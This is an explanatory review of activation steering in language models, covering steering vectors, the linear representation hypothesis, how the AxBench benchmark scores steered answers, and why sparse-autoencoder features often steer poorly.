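# Steering language models toward thousands of concepts: coverage, the efficacy of each vector and generalisation to unseen concepts

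## What activation steering is and what scaling it requires

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing the model's internal state while it runs. It leaves the user's text and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, unchanged. The person steering the model chooses a concept, which is a property the answer should have, such as references to legal terminology. They then add a list of numbers representing that concept to the model's intermediate results. The two familiar alternatives are prompting, which asks for the concept in words, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights or adds new ones.

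The first steering papers each dealt with a few concepts, such as sentiment, toxicity and refusal. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares methods on 500 concepts, and released training data for about 16,000. A method that works for a few concepts won't necessarily work for thousands.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, or list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Some layers also bring in information from earlier tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth,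 it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats the process.

Since the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can add something too. Steering at one layer means replacing the vector h according to

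h ← h + αw

where w is the steering vector and α sets how far to push. The later layers then process the altered vector like any other. Papers call α, or a number that determines it, the steering factor, strength, coefficient or multiplier. Wu and colleagues compute α as the steering factor times the largest activation recorded for the concept in a set of texts, which puts the factors for different concepts on a comparable scale.

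An example with invented numbers shows what the factor does. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, the first for how much the text concerns cars and the second for how legal it sounds. A user wants a note about lending a car to a friend, and at the chosen layer h = (3, 0). Suppose also that this is the last layer, and that the model scores each of three candidate words by multiplying h entry by entry with the word's vector and adding the results. The word vectors are (1, 0) for "car", (0.8, 0.5) for "vehicle" and (0, 1) for "whereas", so the scores are 3, 2.4 and 0. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The steering vector for legal language is w = (0, 1).

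| α | Steered vector | "car" | "vehicle" | "whereas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.2 | (3, 0.2) | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| 10 | (3, 10) | 0.1% | 7% | 93% |

At a steering strength of 0.2, nobody would notice the difference. At 2, the note is still about a car, but the language is stiffer. At 10, the first coordinate is still 3 but has almost no influence, and the model produces "whereas" nine times out of ten, whatever the user asked for.

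The word "vehicle" gains probability until α reaches 3 and then loses it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens rise and then fall in this way in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of words. The few tokens most strongly tied to the concept keep rising as α grows, as "whereas" does here, and those least tied to it keep falling. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there is a middle range of α in which the concept is prominent and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The model is a severe simplification, since real concepts seldom correspond to fixed word lists, but the researchers checked its predictions on eleven language models. They also found that the peak moves with the context, so no single factor for a concept is best in every context.

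Steering can also fail in real models because many layers follow the intervention. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) points out that h + αw may not resemble any vector the model produces on ordinary text. When the sum drifts too far in length or direction, the later layers receive input unlike anything from training, and the output becomes repetitive and less fluent. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that activations sit in separate regions, or basins, and that steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another. In its test of steering English text toward Chinese, some activations, mostly ones in the middle of a word, gave no Chinese token at any strength.

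### The linear representation hypothesis

Using this formula means assuming that a concept has a direction to add. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space, and a text with several properties as a weighted sum of their directions. If legal terminology is one of those directions, adding αw raises its weight in the sum.

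A model must presumably represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The same paper showed that small networks can do this when few properties are present at once. They give the properties almost perpendicular directions, with some interference between them, an arrangement known as superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m concepts occur in any one text, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m as directions and to read each one back with a linear formula, up to a fixed error. For a fixed k, squaring the number of concepts therefore only doubles that figure. They also proved that the required number of dimensions grows almost as fast as k² in any arrangement. Thousands of directions can therefore fit, but only experiments can show whether a particular trained model has a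 usable one for a particular concept.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be called an exception. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers, many on steering, in which researchers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They propose that researchers instead state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer and on one dataset. Because some features are not linear, success with one concept is weak evidence about the next, which is a problem for anyone who wants thousands of steering vectors.

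Even where a concept is linear, the direction that detects it and the direction that produces it may differ. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that a steering vector, which shifts an activation, and a linear probe, which measures one, are different mathematical objects. Computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, but the two transform differently when the coordinates of the space change, so treating one as the other requires an extra assumption. Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this distinction, as their linear probes were among the best concept detectors but among the worst steering vectors.

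### Early steering vectors

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used "steering vector" to mean a vector that makes a model produce one particular sentence, a narrower meaning than the present one. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, in small steps that raised the sentence's probability, while keeping the weights of a small GPT-2 model frozen. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of the model's 12 recovered the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Vectors added to the embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored under 7.

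They then steered toward a property instead of a specific sentence. They subtracted the average vector of 100 positive restaurant reviews from that of 100 negative ones to get a direction for negative sentiment. At a multiplier of 2, this direction changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant", and at 1.5 it produced the word "bitter" over and over.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. When they added the resulting vector, the model completed the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL,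 raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, and the method did not work consistently across behaviours. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. (Later papers usually cite the 2024 conference version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues.) Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one matching the behaviour and one its opposite, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels nearly everything except the behaviour. The team made vectors for seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility, which here means consenting to being changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility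 vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer, but it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers damaged the text, so the team restricted their range.

### Coverage, per-vector efficacy and the cost of one more concept

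With seven vectors a research team can inspect each one and tolerate a weak one. With thousands, three quantities start to compete.

Coverage is the share of the concepts users might want for which a method has an intervention. Nobody has a complete list of those concepts, so researchers measure coverage against a list someone has drawn up, and the result depends on which list they choose. Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of an existing dictionary of sparse autoencoder features. That dictionary covers the whole list by construction, so this doesn't measure its coverage of what users might want.

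Per-vector efficacy is how well the intervention for a single concept works. An effective vector brings the concept into the text, and the text still follows the instruction and reads fluently. An average score can hide large differences between vectors. If 100 vectors in a collection of 1,000 work perfectly and the other 900 do nothing, the mean is the same as if every vector worked a tenth as well as it should. The first collection is useful to someone who can identify the working vectors, but nearly useless to someone who needs one specific concept and uses its vector without testing it.

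Once the method is in place, each new concept requires example texts, computing time, a search for a suitable factor, and a check that the result works. Setting up the method is separate work and can take a lot of effort. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor for each vector. At five minutes each, 16,000 vectors would occupy that processor for about eight weeks, which is manageable, but writing 16,000 sets of contrasting questions would be harder.

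Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, describe the conflict among coverage, efficacy and generalisation. Unsupervised methods produce large numbers of vectors, but they don't guarantee that a particular vector works or let researchers control which concepts are included. Supervised methods produce effective vectors for chosen concepts, but need more data and training for each new concept. They propose training a second network that generates vectors on demand.

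For example, each of these methods could apply the concept "write as a legal contract" to the user instruction "explain how to bake bread".

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labelled data, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. To steer with one, the user searches the directions' text labels for the concept, which takes almost no compute because the directions already exist. The closest label may be "legal terminology" or something narrower, such as the word "hereby". Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels of this kind lean toward single tokens and often miss more abstract concepts. Steering with such a direction might add legal words to a recipe without giving it parties, clauses or obligations. It might also have no visible effect, and the user can only find out by trying it at several steering factors.

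A supervised method begins with examples. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, a language model writes 72 contract-style answers to assorted instructions, the model to be steered writes 72 ordinary answers, and training derives one vector from both sets. Because the examples show whole contracts, the vector has a fair chance of capturing their form as well as their vocabulary. Steering toward another concept, such as a last will and testament, requires repeating the process with new examples.

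A description-driven generator takes the phrase "write as a legal contract" and returns a steering vector. In the best version by Sun and colleagues, the generator also takes the model's activations on the bread instruction as input, so the same description can yield a different vector for a different instruction. The user doesn't have to supply examples or wait for training, and can request a will by typing another phrase. The developers trained the generator beforehand on about 16,000 descriptions with example answers for each. Coverage nominally extends to anything a user can describe, because the generator returns a vector for every phrase, including phrases unlike any in its training data. However, the user can't tell from the vector itself whether it will work.

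## How AxBench scores a steered answer

Testing a steering vector requires steering with it and grading what the model writes. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, does this for 500 concepts at a time. Later teams have added their own methods to its public leaderboard, and its overall score has become the field's common measure. AxBench also tests concept detection (recognising a concept in existing text), but this doesn't affect the steering score.

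### The concepts and their examples

AxBench's concepts are labels for SAE features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote each label after reading texts that activate the feature, and the website Neuronpedia displays the labels.

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (roughly 2 billion parameters) at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B (roughly 9 billion) at layers 20 and 31. Each layer has its own SAE with its own labels, so each of the four settings has its own list of 500 concepts. This dataset is called Concept500. The larger training set, Concept16K, has the same format and covers about 16,000 concepts.

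Each concept has 72 positive examples, which contain the concept, and 72 negative examples, which are ordinary answers. A language model assigns each concept to one of three genres: text, code or mathematics. The instructions for the examples come from a pool for that genre, so a concept about programming syntax gets coding requests.

Any accidental difference between the two groups of examples can end up in the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this on ten AxBench concepts by taking about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The overall score of a vector computed from average activations fell from 0.565 to 0.306. A low score can therefore result from the examples rather than the method.

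### From ten instructions to one score

For each concept, AxBench draws ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of general requests for testing chat models. The steered model answers all ten at each of 14 steering factors, giving 140 answers. AxBench picks the factor with the best average score on five of the instructions, then uses the other five to compute the score at that factor.

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: how clearly the concept appears, whether the answer addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses this scheme and spells out the scales. In that paper, the instruction rating measures how closely the answer relates to the instruction, regardless of whether it is correct: 0 for unrelated, 1 for slightly or indirectly related,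 and 2 for clearly and directly related.

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept rating C, instruction rating I and fluency rating F:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is 0 if any rating is 0. For ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the reciprocals sum to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary average.

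| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give the third and fifth answers the same score. The harmonic mean scores the fifth answer 0 because it isn't fluent, even though it contains the concept and addresses the request. The five overall scores in the table are the only ones possible. Of the 27 combinations of ratings, 19 include a zero and so score 0.

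*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) prints some steered answers with their ratings. Gemma-2-9B, steered with a feature for alcohol, was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the answer scored 1.5. When steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and its overall score was 0.

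As the alcohol example shows, a steered model earns a high score by working the concept into an answer where it doesn't belong, while keeping the answer coherent. This is harder than using a concept that fits the task, such as legal language in a contract, because the instructions are unrelated to the concept. The instruction rating can be generous. Someone describing a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school asked for possible names, and the model, steered with a dinosaur feature, suggested names for a dinosaur channel. The judge gave that answer 2 for following the instruction.

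### What the average conceals

A vector with no effect and a vector that reduces the text to gibberish both get an overall score of 0, although the first may need only a larger factor and the second a smaller one. Only the separate ratings show which failure occurred. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) instead uses a judge with three labels: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. These labels distinguish the two failures but not a good answer from a passable one.

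AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings, then averages the results across answers. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings (2, 0, 2), and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings (0, 2, 2). The overall score is 0, because each answer has a rating of 0 and so a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging the ratings first would give 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Readers therefore can't calculate the overall score from a paper's average ratings alone.

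The last step averages the scores over all 500 concepts, which can hide vectors that fail. An average of 0.6 could mean that every vector gets 1.5 on two of its five answers and 0 on the other three, so a user can generate several answers and keep a good one. It could also mean that 200 vectors get 1.5 on every answer and the other 300 always get 0, in which case generating more answers doesn't help with those 300 concepts. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the leaderboard, which gives only one average for each model and layer.

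Even the separate scores of the 500 concepts would answer the question only roughly. If a vector's answers score 1.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, the average over five answers has a standard error of about 0.34, so the same vector could easily score 0.3 in one run and 0.9 in the next. If all 500 vectors behaved this way, the average over their 2,500 answers would have a standard error of only 0.015. AxBench is therefore much better for comparing methods than for confirming that a particular vector works.

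### Choosing the factor

The protocol tunes the steering factor separately for each concept, which is sensible because a factor that suits one vector can be far too strong for another. The score therefore reflects both the vector and a search over 14 settings, and a user who skips the search should expect worse results. Prompting has no factor to tune, so it gets no such search.

AxBench chooses among 14 factors using only five answers for each, so the choice depends partly on luck. Scoring on the other five instructions keeps that luck from inflating the reported score, but the chosen factor may still be a poor one. Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly describe AxBench as using one factor for all features. It chooses a factor for each concept, so per-concept tuning can't by itself explain why their SAE scores are higher than those of Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen do tune more carefully,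 with 20 answers at each of 20 strengths and repeated cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the test set.

Other researchers choose factors differently, so overall scores may not be comparable even when the formula is the same. Yang and colleagues use one factor per method for every concept. They select it on the same prompts they use for the main evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it is. Xenos and colleagues tune for each concept with cross-validation and consider only settings that keep fluency and relevance above a threshold.

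*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses a different benchmark and scores answers more leniently. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judges whether each answer shows the concept, yes or no. The best result over all steering coefficients counts for each question, with no held-out half. If each of ten coefficients had an independent one-in-ten chance of a yes, at least one would get a yes 65% of the time. The score therefore measures how often at least one coefficient works, and a user who must choose a single coefficient in advance will do worse.

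### How far to trust the judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples and the prompts for the prompt-steering baseline, and it also grades the answers. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research often uses one model to both generate and evaluate outputs. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, methods trained on its examples would benefit, and prompting might too.

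Wu and colleagues checked the judge against people. Yang and colleagues report that five raters graded 30 answers each. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones was 0.58, compared with 0.57 between one human and another. The judge therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but people agree only moderately about what counts as a fluent answer that contains the concept, so a single rating deserves little weight. Averaging over 2,500 answers largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a consistent preference for one method's style.

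For that reason, a check on the ranking of methods is more useful than another correlation. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers on AxBench's three scales, and the people ranked the methods in the same order as the judge did. Their judge was Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, so the result is stronger evidence for the rating scheme than for GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Jørgensen and Hansen compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of Danish bachelor students in a small trial. The students gave some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that it favoured particular steering methods, though the sample was too small to rule this out.

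The judge seems harshest on fluency. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, it rated fluency more strictly than the human raters did. Jørgensen and Hansen picked seven examples at random to illustrate the benchmark, and all seven have a fluency rating of 1, including the answer about "Bonsoir", which contains no mistakes. An answer with a fluency rating of 1 can't score above 1.5 overall. This strictness lowers every method's score, but it changes the ranking only if it lowers some methods' scores more than others.

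Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that the judge rated 0 for the concept although the text was close to it. Steering with a feature labelled "training" produced a drawing of a house made of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. A "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and a "spain" feature led to a code comment in Spanish. Whether these zeros are wrong is debatable, since someone who asked for cavalry might not be satisfied with a horse. In three of their four examples, the concept rating made no difference to the final score, because the answer also got a zero for fluency or for the instruction. Only the cavalry answer would have scored higher, with 1 for a concept rating of 1 and 1.2 for a rating of 2.

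Agreement tends to be higher when the judge has an easier task or a finer scale, although the studies differ too much to isolate the cause. The three-label judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* matched human labels 94% of the time. *MetaSteer* compared GPT-4o-mini with one annotator on 50 steered answers and found an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters) of about 0.70. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini with ratings from 0 to 4, which had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings on 432 samples.

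### How the list of concepts affects the result

Every test concept in AxBench is the label of one of the SAE's features, so the experimenter looks up that feature and steers with its direction. The SAE scores therefore measure whether a feature's direction produces the concept in its label, but they can't reveal gaps in the SAE's coverage.

Taking the concepts from these labels can also lower SAEs' scores when a label is wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "legal terminology" actually responds to formal documents of any kind. Steering with it produces formal prose, the judge finds no legal terms, and the SAE gets a zero because of the wrong label. This is less likely with a supervised vector, because its training examples were written to fit the label.

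Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels matter by replacing them with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that are active mostly on posts with a given tag and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Their SAE scores were much higher than those of Wu and colleagues. Part of that gain comes from selecting good features. But prompting, which uses no features, also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, perhaps because a one-word topic is easier to understand than an automatic description. A method's AxBench score therefore also depends on the wording and difficulty of the concepts.

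Automatic labels tend to describe single tokens, which may also affect how the methods rank. Xu and colleagues criticise AxBench because its concepts are often narrow and aren't organised by subject or level of detail, and because its instructions aren't written with the concepts in mind. Their own benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts in three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), each with three levels. In the personality domain, a first-level concept is autonomy in general, a second-level one is expressing autonomy through self-directed choice, and a third-level one is using the word "self-authored". A language model generated the concepts, questions and answers, which human annotators reviewed. The model also rewrote the questions so that their wording wouldn't suggest the concept.

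For personality concepts in Gemma-2-9B, vectors made by subtracting average activations scored 3.10 out of 4 at each of the first two levels and 0.05 at the third, where the model must produce a specified word. Prompting scored 2.99, 3.21 and 3.17, so the vectors were slightly ahead only on the broadest concepts. Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting often scores higher on AxBench. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on their own concepts. They didn't sort AxBench's concepts by level to check whether prompting's lead is largest on the narrow ones.

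The 512 concepts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* are things people might fear, subjects they might be expert in, personas, moods, and places they might love. Nearly all are broad topics or attitudes that a user might request, and none depends on an SAE's labels. Given the evidence from SteerEval, steering vectors should work better on these concepts than on AxBench's.

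An unsteered model's score also depends on the choice of concepts, because some concepts appear in ordinary answers and the judge gives credit for them. Using a Qwen judge, Xenos and colleagues measured overall scores between 0.15 and 0.17 on AxBench for three unsteered models. In SteerEval, unsteered Gemma-2-9B scored 1.61 out of 4 on the broadest sentiment concepts and 0 on the narrowest. AxBench's leaderboard doesn't include an unsteered model, and its weakest methods average about 0.10. The different judges make a direct comparison unreliable, but the weakest methods' scores may reflect concepts that would have appeared without steering.

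## Steering vectors from sparse autoencoders

An SAE supplies thousands of candidate steering vectors before anyone has chosen a concept. On AxBench, these vectors steer poorly on average. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the vectors themselves, their labels or the way people choose which vector to use.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x from one layer of the language model and computes a longer vector z, with one number for each feature. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

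z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. The number z_f is the activation of feature f on the current token, and row f of W_dec is that feature's direction, w_f. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of feature directions, which is the form that the model's activations take under the linear representation hypothesis.

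With more features than dimensions, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum, and most of them use a large number of features at once. A penalty makes training favour sums with few terms. Jørgensen and Hansen give the quantity that training minimises for Gemma Scope's SAEs as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, weighted by λ. Other SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, ‖z‖₁, instead. That penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it shrinks activations below the values that would reconstruct x best.

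The function σ determines which features count as active. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which has a separate learned threshold θ for each feature:

JumpReLU(v) = v if v ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Suppose the encoder computes 0.4 for a baseball feature and 2.1 for a legal one, and both thresholds are 1. ReLU would keep both numbers, but JumpReLU sets the 0.4, which is probably noise, to zero and leaves the 2.1 unchanged.

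Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and for some layers of Gemma-2-27B. Steering researchers mostly use its dictionaries of about 16,000 or 131,000 features. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even the smaller dictionary has about seven features per dimension. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had already trained much larger SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to talk about the bridge in its answers. A successor to Gemma Scope now covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

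### From a feature to a labelled steering vector

A newly trained feature has only a number until a language model describes the passages that activate it most. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grades each description by having a judge model read it and predict which of a new set of passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. The description and its score both concern only the model's input text, so a description can get a perfect score even if nobody has ever steered with the feature.

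AxBench steers with a feature by adding its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same. They encode x, record the reconstruction error x − x̂, replace z_f with α, decode the result and add the error back. All the other features' terms cancel, which leaves

x_steered = x + (α − z_f) w_f

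Clamping therefore also adds the steering vector, but how much it adds depends on the text. With α = 10, it adds 10 at a token where the feature is inactive and 3 at a token where the activation is already 7. It adds less where the concept is already present, whereas AxBench's method adds the same amount at every token.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a third variant. They add to the feature's activation, decode, and pass the result to the next layer without adding back the reconstruction error. Anything the SAE failed to capture then disappears from the model's computation, even when the steering factor is zero.

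### Why a feature may not steer

The training loss rewards directions that help reconstruct the language model's activations using few features at a time. Neither term of the loss depends on the text the model writes, because training does not use the later layers, which turn activations into words. A feature's label does not show that steering with the feature will produce the labelled concept either, because the label describes the text that activates the feature.

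Arad and colleagues separate the two roles with a list of tokens for each feature. They use the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation, to score every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list. To calculate a feature's input score, they take the tokens that activate it most strongly and find the share that also appear on the list.

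One feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82, because it is active on the word "primary" and its list consists of forms of "primary". When the researchers used it to steer the model's continuation of "She saw a", moderate factors didn't bring in the concept, and a high factor made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, with a list of forms of "hair", has an input score of 0, but steering with it at a suitable factor produced a sentence about a girl in the crowd with "her hair a mess". Someone choosing between the two by their activating text would have picked the layer 8 feature, which was worse for steering.

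In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of the two Gemma models, those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and almost no effect on their listed tokens. The reverse was true of features in the last third, and those in between tended to score low on both measures.

On AxBench, which tests 500 concepts at a time, Wu and colleagues report an average overall score of 0.165 out of 2 for SAE steering, with a range of 0.140 to 0.191 across the four combinations of model and layer. Xenos and colleagues, using a different judge, measured about the same score for models with no steering. SAEs from outside Gemma Scope also score low. Wang and colleagues trained 90 of their own on three models, including one from the Qwen family, and the SAEs' average scores before any selection ranged from 0.133 to 0.171.

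Wu and colleagues also tried to find a better feature for each concept by using the labelled training examples. Their variant, SAE-A, records each feature's highest activation on each example and computes the feature's AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher value than one without it. It then selects the feature with the highest AUROC. On separate test texts, this raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance. The steering score, however, fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

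A labelled feature steers toward its concept only if the label matches what activates the feature, and what activates the feature matches what its direction causes. An AUROC of 0.695 means that many features are poor detectors of the concept in their own label, so the first condition often fails. SAE-A largely fixes this, but steering doesn't improve, which suggests that the second condition also fails. AUROC depends on the encoder, while steering depends on the decoder direction and how later layers process it, an effect that SAE-A's selection doesn't measure.

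Selecting features by how well they detect a concept may even favour the wrong ones, since Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores rarely have strong effects on the output. Features with both are also awkward to steer with. One for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. It promoted what tends to follow "contact", as a feature that responds to a word in the input might.

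Even a feature that does change the output may change it differently in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed single features from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, but the later layers respond differently in different sentences. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 5 of 7,715 eligible ones in one kind of SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third pushed the output in one consistent direction.

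This test is severe because a useful steering vector for France could raise "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another, and Hoang and colleagues would not count that as one direction. They also removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering adds a feature at many times that strength. Still, the result shows that a fixed direction inside the model doesn't necessarily change the text in a fixed way, so success on one prompt is weak evidence that steering will work on the next.

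Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a label that fails as the steering strength changes. Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength, but they tested features over a grid of strengths, alone and in combination, and compared them with random directions. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature should have raised that share, but it fell to 34.4% at a coefficient of +500, where the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and to zero at +1000.

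The philosopher's voice usually came with heavy repetition, and only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of it, against 89 of 96 without steering. Steering a similarly labelled feature in Gemma-2-2B with a coefficient of −200 left nearly 90% of answers intact. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and every answer adopted a collective "we", which had appeared in 6% before. Fewer disclaimers are expected from suppressing a feature with this label, but the label gives no reason to expect the "we".

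It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch, which they attribute to the text already breaking down at the strengths where a change of voice would appear. They also found that three features with nearly perpendicular directions could substitute for one another, so no single one fully represented the concept in its label. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks such as recipes intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced recipes with codes in place of ingredients.

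### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

A concept may also have no feature. Training minimises the total reconstruction error over a large body of text, and a direction for a common topic reduces that total far more than one for a rare topic. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest this as a likely reason why widely discussed topics worked better in their experiment. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough.

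Besides filling gaps, a larger dictionary can divide concepts that a smaller one keeps whole. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier findings that several narrow features may replace one general feature. A general feature, such as one for words starting with L, may also stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead. Someone looking for legal terminology may then find separate features for contracts, citations and court names, none of which covers the whole concept.

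*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests using such fragments together. In its experiments, picking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour wasn't the best way to steer toward it. Features closely aligned with the direction of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so a selection rule can include these neighbours too.

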